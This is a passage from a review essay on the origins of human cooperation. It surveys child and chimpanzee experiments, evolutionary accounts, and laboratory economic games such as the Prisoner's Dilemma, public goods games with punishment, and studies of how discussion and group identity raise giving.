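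Warneken, Lohse and colleagues (2011), in *Young children share the spoils after collaboration*, found that three-year-olds divide food even when it arrives in a single pile, whereas chimpanzees in a similar task tended to monopolise it. Tomasello and colleagues report that this discouraged subordinate chimpanzees from working with dominant ones. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, reports that when working alone and working with a partner bring equal rewards, chimpanzees choose each equally often, while children prefer to work with a partner.

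Apes can be fairer when it benefits them. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021), in *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, let one ape propose a division of food that the other could refuse. Proposers made fairer offers when their partner had an alternative. They seem to have been responding to their partner's bargaining power, which the lucky child in the single-round marble game did not face.

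The children's generosity still has a plausible strategic origin. Hamann and colleagues suggest that early humans who took more than their share would have found fewer partners, so selection favoured those inclined to share. With only a single round, the children could not have been sharing to secure cooperation in later rounds, but they could still have inherited this inclination. They may also have been concerned for their reputations, since the paired children came from the same kindergarten.

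### What children do once there is a "we"

By the age of three, children treat an agreement to do something together as binding. In experiments that Li and colleagues review, three-year-olds who had made such a commitment resisted a tempting alternative more often than those who had not, and were more likely to "take leave" of their partner before stopping. They also did so more often when an adult merely described the activity as something "we" were doing, rather than something "you" and "I" were doing side by side. They protested more when a partner deliberately gave up than when a partner did not know how the game worked.

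Three-year-olds also apply a group's rules to its members. In one experiment they objected more when a member of their own group broke one of its conventions than when an outsider did. In another, researchers invited children to join a university group with the words "We are Duke!" and asked them to set up a tea party. The children followed an adult's choice of cup more often when the adult described it as what people always do at Duke than as a personal preference.

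Children begin to favour their group as a whole at four to five. At that age, children in a minimal group, based only on the colour of their clothes, like, help and share with its members more than with outsiders, and are more loyal in keeping their secrets. At five, they show more signs of guilt when a member of their group does something wrong than when an outsider does, and are more willing to make amends.

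Li and colleagues see this as a childhood version of their two evolutionary steps, from partners to groups. The ages only partly fit. Favouritism and collective guilt appear later than helping a partner and personal guilt, but children follow and enforce social norms by three, the same age they honour commitments to one partner. Li and colleagues propose following the same children over several years to see whether the group skills grow out of the earlier ones.

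The evidence that children value the group's standards for their own sake is also weak. Children are more generous when someone is watching, as they would be if they cared about their reputation. But Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-year-olds sometimes shared with a needy recipient even though nobody would have known whether they did. They acknowledge that more studies of unobserved children are needed.

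### Captive apes and wild hunters

The primatologist Christophe Boesch has long disputed these comparisons. In *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*, he objects that most claims of human uniqueness rest on comparing white, middle-class Westerners with captive chimpanzees. Boesch (2012) adds that captivity is so safe and unchallenging that it makes social and cognitive development less demanding.

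Tomasello and Call, in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, reply that there is no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence, especially from apes raised by humans, that they have more. Brosnan's results fit this reply, because both successful chimpanzee pairs came from a small group with unusually extensive experience with laboratory tasks. But if upbringing matters that much, the results of testing a dozen captive animals depend on their histories as well as their species.

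Boesch's own observations come from the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, where he and Hedwige Boesch described chimpanzees taking distinct roles when hunting monkeys. A "driver" chases the monkey, "blockers" close off its escape and an "ambusher" makes the kill. Tomasello and colleagues think that each chimpanzee may simply go where it has the best chance of a catch, given where the others are. The division of the meat gives this explanation some support. At Taï, 83 per cent of bystanders got some meat, and at Gombe bystanders got more than hunters. Hunters at Taï do get more than bystanders, as they would if participation earned a share, but Tomasello and colleagues attribute this to the hunters being near the kill.

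The anthropologist Christopher Boehm sees a "collective mind" in border patrols as well, where leadership shifts and chimpanzees glance at each other when they find an intruder. Tomasello answers that such observations allow several interpretations, which only experiments can distinguish. In one experiment, the behaviour of chimpanzees in groups depended mainly on dominance and personal relationships. He also concedes that most of the tests have involved pairs and nearly all have involved food, which may inhibit cooperation. The experiments therefore justify a narrower conclusion than his theory needs. They show that captive chimpanzees do little to form joint goals when there is food to be won, but not how wild chimpanzees behave on patrol.

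### Upbringing

Children in these studies have spent years among adults who praise sharing and tell them to keep promises. The developmental psychologist Melanie Killen argues that Tomasello underrates this influence. He replies that teaching matters little between the ages of one and three. In his view, toddlers learn mostly on their own, by finding that sharing improves a relationship and cheating damages it, and begin to absorb the norms of their group after three.

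This reply works better for the findings on toddlers than for those on older children. At 18 months, for example, children try to bring back a partner who stops playing, which human-raised chimpanzees did not do. But the clearest results on sharing and commitment come from three-year-olds, and those on coordination and favouritism from children of four or five. Li and colleagues think humans evolved to learn from a culture, so children's particular loyalties and standards depend on the culture they grow up in. They do not claim that these abilities follow directly from genes. On this view upbringing helps produce the abilities, but experiments in one kind of society cannot show which of the results would appear in every other.

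### The evolutionary story

Tomasello and colleagues call their account speculative, and its dates have changed. In 2012 they suggested that scavenging came first and that active collaborative hunting began perhaps 800,000 years ago. Li and colleagues now propose that joint agency began about two million years ago, with hunting and scavenging together. In a comment published with the 2012 article, the philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that group-mindedness arose before large groups, and that cooperation with strangers became a serious problem and competition between groups intensified only when farming began. Tomasello and colleagues replied that estimates of group size based on the brains of early humans suggest that groups had reached a critical size between 400,000 and 150,000 years ago.

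Sterelny also doubted that early hunting was ever a pure stag hunt. Even if a hunting party needs every member, each would prefer that someone else stand closest to the leopard. If so, joint agency needed a way to control shirkers from the start, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tomasello and colleagues replied that when people depended on each other for food, the benefits of cooperation would have outweighed most of the temptation to shirk.

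The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes questioned the other half of the model, the hare that a hunter must give up to pursue the stag. A chimpanzee that leaves a fig tree to chase a monkey can return to the figs, and a scavenger's marrow bones stay where they are. Tomasello and colleagues answered that the stag hunt is a metaphor, in which the "hare" may be time, energy or safety. This interpretation saves the model but makes it hard to falsify, because almost any joint activity that takes effort now qualifies as a stag hunt.

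Hawkes prefers an explanation by the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy. Hrdy argues that human mothers, unlike other ape mothers, relied on helpers and had another baby before the last could feed itself, so infants who were good at engaging adults were more likely to survive. This would explain why social skills appear years before a child can forage. Tomasello and colleagues respond that useful adult traits often begin to develop in childhood, and that marmosets and their relatives share child care without developing joint goals or commitments. By 2018, however, Tomasello accepted that shared child care had probably played a larger part than he had allowed.

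## Laboratory games for money and how well game theory predicts them

Researchers who pay adults to play games can set the costs and benefits instead of estimating them, and can explain the rules, which is difficult in studies of animals and small children. Game theory then gives an exact prediction for players who care only about their own money and reason correctly. In most of the games in this section, players also cannot talk and have no shared group to identify with, so the games test how much the strategic account can explain without social identity.

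### The Prisoner's Dilemma played once

Game theory predicts that self-interested players will never cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play once with a stranger. In 130 one-off experiments, however, the average cooperation rate was 47 per cent, according to an analysis cited in *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

The cooperation rate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on the payoffs. In 2016 the economist Gary Charness and colleagues used a game in which a lone defector earned 7, a lone cooperator earned 1 and two defectors earned 2 each. About 23 per cent of players cooperated when mutual cooperation paid 3 each, and 60 per cent when it paid 6, according to *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schneider and Shields, 2022). Raising that payoff from 3 to 6 cuts the gain from defecting against a cooperator from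 4 to 1 and raises the pair's total gain from cooperating from 2 to 8. Defection is dominant in both cases, so standard game theory predicts no change.

Charness and colleagues concluded that people care about the pair's total earnings. But players who dislike inequality would behave the same way in these games, because mutual cooperation always paid both players equally. Suppose a player values an outcome at

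(1 − α) × own payoff − α × the difference between the two payoffs,

where α is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for one who cares only about equality. If mutual cooperation pays 4 each, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 4 − 4α and defecting is worth 7 − 13α. The player therefore cooperates if α exceeds 1/3. Against a defector, the same player always defects. For two such players the Prisoner's Dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which each wants to cooperate if the other will.

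Schneider and Shields separated inequality aversion from concern for total earnings by making mutual cooperation pay one player 4 and the other 6. For the player who gets 4, the required α rises from 1/3 to 3/7, so inequality aversion implies less cooperation than in the equal game, while concern for total earnings implies more. These players did cooperate less. For the player who gets 6, the required α falls to 1/5, but these players cooperated at almost the same rate as in the equal game (36 against 35 per cent). They did cooperate more when they moved second and knew that their partner had cooperated, so doubt about the disadvantaged partner may have held them back when both moved at once.

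Larger stakes reduce cooperation but don't eliminate it. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. In one analysis of 574 contestants, 53 per cent split. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that contestants cooperated less as the jackpot grew. However, the show is a weak test of generosity because contestants talk before choosing, they choose in front of an audience, and splitting costs them money only if the other player also splits. If the other player steals, they get nothing either way.

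### The Prisoner's Dilemma repeated

To test direct reciprocity, experimenters need a game with no known last round. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan did this by deciding at random after each round whether the game continued. Cooperation in the first round rose only from 19 to 36 per cent as the chance of another round rose from about 0.1 to 0.9.

Later experimenters let people play many repeated games in succession, with a new partner each time. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 such papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices, and estimated what Roth and Murnighan would have found with more experienced players. After rescaling, Roth and Murnighan's payoffs match those of the donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. In that game, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of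 another round is at least 1/3. The table shows the estimated rate of cooperation in the first round.

| Chance of another round | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

New players hardly respond to the chance of meeting again, but experienced players respond strongly. This pattern holds across all the payoffs in the pooled data. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of players cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent when it could not.

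In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó also compared games that ended at random with games of a known length that lasted equally long on average. When the length is known, self-interested players should defect in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first. As this reasoning implies, people cooperated more when the end was uncertain. The difference is less clear in public goods games, where one study reviewed by Dal Bó and Fréchette found similar contributions overall, but contributions fell more from the first round to the last when players knew the length.

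These results are the best laboratory evidence for the strategic account, because the condition that decides whether tit-for-tat resists defectors also separates high from low cooperation. But meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the share of players who cooperated in the first round of the seventh game ranged from 0 to 87 per cent, depending on the payoffs and the chance that the game would continue.

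Much of this variation comes from doubt about the partner. If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until someone defects, cooperation is the better choice in the donation game above only when the chance of another round is at least 1/2, rather than 1/3. Economists call cooperation risk-dominant when it passes this test. By the fifteenth game, 63 per cent of players cooperated where cooperation was risk-dominant and 20 per cent where it was not.

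Dal Bó and Fréchette explain more by asking how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate. In the donation game with a 0.9 chance of another round, the player needs to be only at least one-eighteenth confident, which is also the smallest share of tit-for-tat players that could spread among defectors. Cooperation is common only where the required confidence is low. This partly answers the complaint that the folk theorem allows almost any outcome, by identifying when people tend to reach the cooperative one.

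### Why giving declines

In a typical public goods experiment, each of four players receives 20 units per round, and every unit contributed pays 0.4 units to each player. On average, people begin by contributing about half of their money. Across 237 published games, contributions then fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points per round.

Economists have usually explained this decline by conditional cooperation, in which most people contribute if others do and cut back when others give less than they expected. This explanation implies that people have social preferences, meaning that they care about other people's payoffs as well as their own, because a selfish player who understood the game would give nothing in a single round whatever the others did. The biologist Maxwell Burton-Chellew and his colleagues propose instead that people want to earn money, misunderstand how to do it, and learn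 from their losses.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by replacing the other players with computers. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divide into the same types as when they play with humans, including conditional cooperators who match what the computers give. Nobody benefits from money given to a computer, so concern for others cannot explain these contributions. People who misunderstood the game also contributed more.

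Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, repeated the computer test with 616 participants in Lausanne. They told participants that the computers would play at random and that no other person would gain or lose, yet 82 per cent contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of their money. The same people then played nine rounds in fixed groups of four humans, where contributions began at just under half of their money. The researchers varied the information each group received after every round.

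| Information after each round | Change in contributions per round (percentage points) | Groups with a significant downward trend |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 24% |
| What others contributed | −1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | −3.6 | 70% |
| Both | −3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell almost twice as fast in groups that saw both contributions and their own earnings as in groups that saw only contributions. Players who understood the rules could have worked out their earnings from the contributions, so the extra information should have made no difference. When the participants played with computers again at the end, those who had seen their earnings had learned the most.

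The experiment gives weaker grounds for dismissing conditional cooperation. Seeing others' contributions did not significantly speed up the decline, but the estimate was imprecise. It is compatible with an effect of up to 2.2 points per round, which is larger than the estimated 1.7-point difference between seeing only one's own earnings and seeing only others' contributions. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked people about their motives, 60 per cent said they had tried to earn as much as possible or to earn more than others. The other 40 per cent said they had wanted equal outcomes or the most money for the group, which counts against describing participants in general as confused egoists.

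In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the confusion by giving participants extra training and requiring them to answer a quiz correctly before starting. These participants gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of behavioural types differed too. By the researchers' own test, no more than 4 per cent still misunderstood the game.

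Strømland, Koppel and colleagues object to that test in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024). Participants were told what the others had contributed and asked which contribution would earn them the most. Burton-Chellew's group had instead asked whether the best contribution depends on what others contribute. The answer is no, but 74 per cent of the trained participants in one of Wang's two experiments got it wrong. Some may have thought that their choice could influence others within the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström add in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024) that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary training, and that people still gave substantial amounts to the computers. In their *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues maintain that experimenters should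 minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation.

Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategy would earn an individual the most and which would earn the group the most. The researchers found no significant effect on contributions, on beliefs about others or on how people wanted to respond to them. If ignorance of the best strategy caused most of the giving, this information should have reduced contributions.

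These experiments suggest that the ordinary public goods game greatly overstates altruism, but that some of the altruism is real. People give even to computers, so contributions are a poor measure of concern for others. The extra giving to humans after careful training is better evidence of such concern. People's own reports are not a reliable guide to how many were confused. Only 2.8 per cent of the participants in the one-off experiment by Struwe and colleagues said that they had not fully understood the task, while three-quarters of those in Lausanne failed a basic question about the payoffs.

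### The jump after a restart

When experimenters unexpectedly restart the game after the last round, contributions jump back up. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, for example, giving in ordinary groups started just below half, declined over ten rounds and recovered in round 11. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that contributions decline because people learn that giving loses money, since they should not forget that when the game restarts.

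Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, found that the jump in contributions after a restart disappears when nobody can see what others contribute. This suggests that people give after a restart partly as a strategy to encourage others to give. But the jump also occurs among people who know that their partners are computers programmed to replicate human decisions. Burton-Chellew therefore attributes the jump to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs.

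Restarts have a similar effect among people with years of experience and much more at stake. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 borrowing groups in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The groups, which typically had five members, repaid a shared loan every month, and all members lost access to future credit if the group failed to repay in full. Each member's monthly share was about a quarter of their expected profits. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of the scheduled payment paid on time fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points per month, then jumped by 4.24 points when the new loan began. After each restart, it fell faster than before.

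Confusion is a poor explanation for this pattern, because borrowers on their fourth loan understood the arrangement. Sabin and colleagues also argue that changes in strategy or ability to pay don't explain it. Borrowers described themselves and others as becoming "relaxed" or "tired of paying", and the lender's staff reminded them of their duties to the group before each new loan. Motivation seems to fade and then revive with a reminder, which neither fixed preferences nor steady learning would produce. But these loans are only loosely comparable to the laboratory games. A group must repay in full to keep its credit, so paying can be in a member's own interest when the others pay, as in a stag hunt.

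### Paying to punish

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported influential evidence for social preferences in 2002. In their experiment, 240 students played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 money units per round and could keep them or contribute them to a group project, which returned 0.4 units to every member for each unit contributed. The groups changed after every round so that no two people met twice. Each student played six rounds with punishment and six without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each groupmate had contributed and could then pay to reduce that person's earnings by 3 units for each unit spent.

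Without punishment, giving fell over the rounds, and in the last one about three-quarters of players gave 5 units or less, whereas with punishment more than three-quarters gave 15 or more. Over the six rounds, 84 per cent of players punished someone at least once and about a third did so more than five times. In roughly three-quarters of these punishments, a player who had given more than average punished one who had given less.

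A free rider who loses money to punishment may contribute more in the next round, but the punisher will not be in that group. Self-interested players should therefore never punish, and free riders who expect this should not be deterred. Fehr, Gächter and others call the disposition behind such punishment strong reciprocity, a readiness to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors even when it will never pay. They argue that its proximate cause is anger. Confusion about the return on contributions does not easily explain the punishment, because the punisher is paying only to make someone else poorer.

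The same disposition may not drive both cooperation and punishment, though. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, describes a one-off public goods game in which free riders punished as much as cooperators did. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested whether people act to uphold group norms or to protect their own gains from exchange. People consistently acted to protect their own gains. They avoided spending money to reform defectors who threatened only other people, and preferred to cooperate with defectors they had punished themselves. This kind of punishment looks like bargaining for better treatment, even if the punisher feels only anger.

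The philosopher Francesco Guala accepted in 2012 that people will pay to punish in the laboratory, but doubted that this sustains cooperation elsewhere. In his survey of field evidence, people in small societies mostly control offenders through gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which require little sacrifice from each person. When they use harsher punishment, they usually coordinate it so that nobody bears the burden or the risk of revenge alone. Costly punishment may still be important despite being scarce, since people rarely have to carry out a credible threat. But Fehr and Gächter's experiment rules out both revenge and coordination, which may matter most outside the laboratory.

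In 2006, Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein questioned economists' tendency to assume that players apply general reasoning to the game as the instructions describe it. If the human mind instead consists of mechanisms that evolved to respond to particular cues, telling players that nobody will ever know their names may not change how those mechanisms work. The laboratory also contains many signs of ordinary social life, such as other students in the waiting room and an experimenter who will look at the results. Anonymous giving and punishment would then reflect how people normally deal with others, rather than a preference for sacrificing without return.

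Like critics of the mismatch hypothesis, Fehr and his colleagues reply that people cooperate and punish more when they can build a reputation. But people can give less in an anonymous game than in a public one and still give more than benefits them, as in Delton and colleagues' model of uncertain repetition.

### Sorting players by their preferences

Repeated games make motives especially hard to identify. A person who cooperates when the game is likely to continue may care about the partner or may only want the partner to keep cooperating. Earlier studies found mixed evidence of a link between generosity and cooperation in these games. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, instead sorted people by their social preferences before the repeated game began.

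In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, 1,074 students in Cologne and Bonn said what they would do if their partner had already cooperated. They could cooperate too, earning each player €15, or defect and take €25 while the partner got nothing. The researchers classed the 44 per cent who would cooperate as prosocial and the rest as selfish. Most students then joined groups of about ten that were all prosocial, all selfish or mixed, and played 20 repeated games with changing partners from their group.

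With these payoffs, self-interested players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. The researchers set that chance at 0.6 in two experiments and 0.8 in a third. The table shows average cooperation in the opening round.

| | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, players knew how their group was formed | 72% | 35% | 18% |
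| 0.6, players did not know | 68% | 46% | 22% |
| 0.8, players knew | 85% | 67% | 40% |

At 0.6, selfish groups behaved much as game theory predicts, cooperating only 11 per cent of the time in the last ten games. Prosocial groups kept cooperating even though self-interest cannot support cooperation at that level. In an extended version with 40 games, prosocial groups still cooperated 61 per cent of the time over the second half, against 22 per cent for selfish groups. Even so, tit-for-tat was the prosocial players' most common strategy, and only about 9 per cent of their play matched unconditional cooperation. The two types did not differ in intelligence.

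The mixed groups help to explain why earlier studies found so little. When the chance of another round was 0.6, cooperation in these groups fell towards the level of the selfish groups, even though half their members were prosocial. People who want to cooperate only with cooperators soon stop when many partners defect, so their behaviour no longer shows their preferences. Raising the chance of another round to 0.8 nearly doubled cooperation in mixed groups and more than doubled it in selfish ones. Both repetition and social preferences therefore increase cooperation, and neither explains all of it.

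This is stronger evidence of social preferences than ordinary public goods games provide, because a player who already knows the partner's choice and has only two outcomes to compare is less likely to misunderstand the game. Groups that heard no announcement behaved almost the same way, so the result probably doesn't depend on the announcement making prosocial players feel like members of a group of "good people". The sorting doesn't show why prosocial players reject the extra €10. They might dislike inequality, feel guilty or want to follow a norm. In a separate task they were more willing to obey an arbitrary rule that cost them money, which fits the norm explanation.

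### What it means for game theory to fail

When a player contributes in a one-off social dilemma, this contradicts a prediction based on both game theory and assumptions about the player, such as that payoffs are amounts of money. If players dislike inequality enough, their payoffs differ from the amounts shown on the screen, and mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. A theorist who explains giving this way has to measure the dislike of inequality separately, as Kölle and colleagues did.

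A second assumption is that players reason well enough to find their best choice. If they don't, they should sometimes give even when no one else can benefit, and give less as they learn. Much of the giving in public goods games fits this pattern, as does the slow adjustment of newcomers to repeated games. Such errors are compatible with a strategic account in which people learn which choices earn the most, but they make that account less useful for predicting what people will do the first time they play.

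The model of the agent may also be wrong in a way that more accurate assumptions about payoffs or reasoning ability would not fix. Hagen and Hammerstein's participants respond to cues instead of calculating returns, and the borrowers in Sierra Leone seem to lose and recover their motivation while the rules stay the same. Standard theory also leaves out team reasoning, which could lead players to choose differently even when the payoffs are the same and nobody makes a mistake.

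## Experiments that let strangers talk or compete as a group

Players in most of the games described so far chose without talking to each other. Robyn Dawes, John Orbell and Alphons van de Kragt spent ten years studying what happens when strangers can talk first, and Caporael and colleagues summarized the results in 1989. More than 1,000 people in Oregon, Utah and Arizona took part. About two-thirds were students, and the rest were townspeople, many of them unemployed.

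One by one, the researchers removed selfish reasons for giving. Each person held a promissory note, usually for $4 to $6, and decided once, in private, whether to give it all or keep it all. They tried to keep friends out of the same group, tested everyone's understanding of the payoffs and paid people one at a time. Players therefore could not repay a gift, punish a refusal or build a reputation with each other.

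### Greed and fear

Most of the experiments used a step-level game, in which a group earns a bonus only if enough of its members give. In one version, seven strangers had $5 each, and all seven received a $10 bonus if at least five (three in some groups) gave their $5. If enough people gave, anyone who had kept their $5 left with $15.

A selfish player might keep the money out of greed for the $15, or out of fear of losing $5 if too few others give. The researchers promised some groups that givers would get their money back if the effort failed, to remove the fear. In other groups, they limited everyone to $10 if it succeeded, to remove the greed.

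| Version | Too few give: giver, keeper | Enough give: giver, keeper | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0, $5 | $10, $15 | 51% |
| Money-back guarantee | $5, $5 | $10, $15 | 58% |
| No free ride | $0, $5 | $10, $10 | 87% |

Greed seems to have discouraged people from contributing much more than fear did. This fits the strategic account, because without free riding the game resembles a stag hunt. It is harder to explain in strategic terms why 51 per cent of people contributed in the standard game.

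A player in that game gains by giving only if exactly four others give, in which case a fifth gift turns $5 into $10. In every other case giving loses the player $5, so a selfish player should give only if the chance of being the decisive fifth is more than one-half. If the other six all give with the same probability, independently of each other, this chance never exceeds 33 per cent. When the researchers repeated the experiment and asked people to estimate the chance, the nine givers in the standard game put it at 29 per cent on average. At that chance, giving would lose them money on average, although nine people is a small sample.

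### Ten minutes of talk

The researchers next let 12 groups of seven discuss the game before choosing. Every group decided who should give, most often by lottery, and everyone selected gave. Self-interest could explain this, because ten of the groups selected exactly as many givers as they needed, so each person selected knew the bonus depended on their gift.

To separate talking from planning, the researchers formed groups of nine that needed five gifts to earn the bonus, but told members this number only after the discussion. In other groups, members drew poker chips to select the five people who could give.

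| | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could give | 47% | 84% |
| Only five people, chosen by lot, could give | 84% | 100% |

Discussion alone raised giving from 47 to 84 per cent, and all ten groups that talked but did not choose who would give earned the bonus. Nearly nine in ten of the givers in these groups said afterwards that they had expected enough others to give without them, so they believed they were giving up $5 for nothing. But they may have based that expectation on their own choice, since people who have just cooperated tend to assume that others did too.

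Contrary to the researchers' expectations, only 64 per cent of players gave in a "super-simple" game where groups of five earned a bonus only if all five members gave. None of the five groups earned it. Caporael and colleagues suggest that the players lacked the trust that comes with a shared identity. Not giving may also have been sensible, because giving pays only if the chance that all four others will give is above 50 per cent. If the four decide independently and are equally likely to give, each must be at least about 84 per cent likely to do so. The five people chosen by lot in the silent groups of nine faced the same payoffs and gave more often, but the difference may be chance, since only 25 people played the super-simple game.

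### Giving that cannot help the giver

In the next experiment, five people in each group of nine could again give, but each received the bonus only if the other four all gave. Keeping the money therefore left a person $5 better off, whatever the others did. Without discussion, 28 per cent gave, compared with 24 out of 25 people after discussion.

This is the programme's strongest evidence against an explanation based on monetary payoffs, because giving could not be profitable whatever people believed about the others. But there were few groups, and the 25 choices were not independent, since people who had talked together could influence each other.

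### Two groups and a change of beneficiary

Perhaps discussion simply reminds people of their conscience. If so, it should also make them more generous to strangers who were not part of the conversation. To test this, the researchers randomly divided sets of 14 people into two groups of seven, in separate rooms. Each person could keep $6 or give it up so that six other people received $2 each. If everyone gave, each person finished with $12.

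The researchers first told half the groups that their gifts would go to their own members. They told the rest that their gifts would go to the other group, and that they would receive that group's gifts. Three minutes before the decision, after any discussion had ended, the researchers told half the groups of each kind that the beneficiaries had changed.

| Beneficiary at first | Beneficiary in the end | No discussion | Discussion |
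|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | Own group | 38% | 79% |
| Other group | Other group | 20% | 29% |
| Own group | Other group | 30% | 59% |
| Other group | Own group | 45% | 32% |

When the beneficiary stayed the same, discussion raised giving by 41 points if the money went to the person's own group and by only 9 if it went to the other group. This counts against a general conscience but does not rule out a selective one. In a commentary printed with the article, the psychologist Dennis Krebs pointed out that people had made an agreement only with their own group, so keeping the money would break their word only if that group was due to receive it.

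The groups whose beneficiary changed are a problem for the identity explanation. If people give because discussion makes them care about their own group, they should largely stop when the money goes elsewhere. Yet 59 per cent still gave, about twice the rate in the silent groups with the same change. The last row is an equal problem, because only 32 per cent gave even though they had talked with their group and then learned that it would benefit after all.

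The beneficiary that groups had in mind while talking made an average difference of 38.5 points, compared with 11.5 for the actual beneficiary. Caporael and colleagues acknowledge that the initial belief mattered more, but still read the experiment as general support for a bias towards one's own group. This reading is too favourable to their theory. They could reply that a sense of "we" develops only when a group discusses something it can achieve for itself. That would explain the 32 per cent, but not why so many people gave to the other group after the change.

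### Promises, guilt and norms

People who discuss a social dilemma often agree to cooperate, and they may then do so because they promised. Another explanation is that discussion makes people identify with the group and care about its welfare. In 1994 the psychologists Norbert Kerr and Cynthia Kaufman-Gilliland tested the two explanations by varying how much one person's cooperation would help the group. Someone who cares about the group has less reason to cooperate when it would help little, but someone who promised still has a commitment to keep. Discussion increased cooperation even when cooperating helped little, which favoured the promise explanation.

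Promises could also explain the results of the earlier experiments. In a study that Dawes and colleagues published in 1977, strangers who discussed an irrelevant topic, the distribution of incomes in Eugene, Oregon, gave no more than strangers who had not talked. In the groups of seven that chose which members would give, 70 per cent of givers cited the group's decision as their reason. People who had agreed to give to their own group may have still felt bound to give after the beneficiary changed.

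The economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg proposed in 2006 that people keep promises nobody can enforce because breaking them brings guilt. People feel guilty when they give others less than those others expected, and a promise raises expectations. In their experiments, promises made people more trustworthy, and those who thought their partner expected more of them were more likely to cooperate. Guilt explains the 59 per cent less well, because after the change of beneficiary, keeping the money no longer harmed the people who had heard the promise. For guilt to explain their giving, givers would have had to feel that the strangers in the other room were counting on them too.

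The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri attributes the effect of discussion to social norms. She argues that people follow a norm if they expect enough others to follow it and think that others expect the same of them. Talking about the dilemma reminds people of the norm of keeping promises and creates both expectations. Her account could explain almost every result of the two-group experiment, depending on which norm people thought applied, so a convincing test has to measure their expectations before they choose.

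Another commentator, the psychologist Gene Heyman, suggested that people who thought their gift unnecessary gave anyway because it seemed unfair to leave with $15 when others left with $10. People who dislike such inequality give when they expect others to, and an agreement makes them expect it. The same motive might even explain gifts to the group in the other room, if people assumed that group had reached a similar agreement and was about to give to them.

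Agreements therefore explain more of these results than a sense of belonging does, but people may take a promise more seriously when they make it to a group they feel part of.

### Strategic replies

Several commentators thought the researchers had overlooked selfish reasons for giving. The psychologist Howard Rachlin argued that promises change what people expect others to do, which can make giving more profitable. This could be true in the step-level game, where a gift is sometimes decisive, but it cannot explain why 24 of 25 people gave when keeping the money always earned $5 more.

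Rachlin also noted that the experimenters could see every choice. Douglas Kenrick, another psychologist, added that a person who kept the money might later meet a group member and have to lie about it, and that people feel good about themselves when they do the right thing. These motives were also present in the groups that did not talk, where only 28 per cent gave. They can explain the increase only if breaking an agreement makes the shame or the risk much greater, so the explanation still depends on promises. Robin Dunbar objected that the players were giving away money they had only just received, and predicted that they would give less of their own. He may be right about the level of giving, but the money was equally new to the groups that did not talk, so its newness does not explain the increase.

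The biologists Alasdair Houston and William Hamilton offered a version of the mismatch hypothesis, comparing the players to a butterfly beating against a windowpane. They thought people might treat any group they meet face to face as a lasting one. They suggested running the experiment by post to see whether the generosity disappeared.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides illustrated the same point with an imaginary wasp that spends its adult life inside a fig with a single mate. Because it never meets any other wasp, selection would favour helping any wasp it encounters. Researchers who put several of these wasps together would see them help unrelated strangers, and might wrongly conclude that the theory of natural selection had failed. Both replies still imply that the players were not working out their own advantage.

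### A common fate without conversation

Feeling like a group can make people cooperate more even when they cannot talk, which suggests that discussion does not work only through promises. Marilynn Brewer and Roderick Kramer tested this with a shared pool of points that refilled slowly. Each person could take points from the pool, and a lottery would set the points' value in money. Some people learned that one lottery would set the value for everyone, while others learned that each subgroup would have its own. Those who shared a lottery left more in the pool.

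Brewer and Kramer also gave people false reports about who was depleting the pool. People took less when members of their own subgroup seemed to be responsible, and more when the other subgroup did. In her commentary on the 1989 article, Brewer reported that during a shortage, people who had been led to see everyone as one group cut their use sharply, while the others rushed to take what was left.

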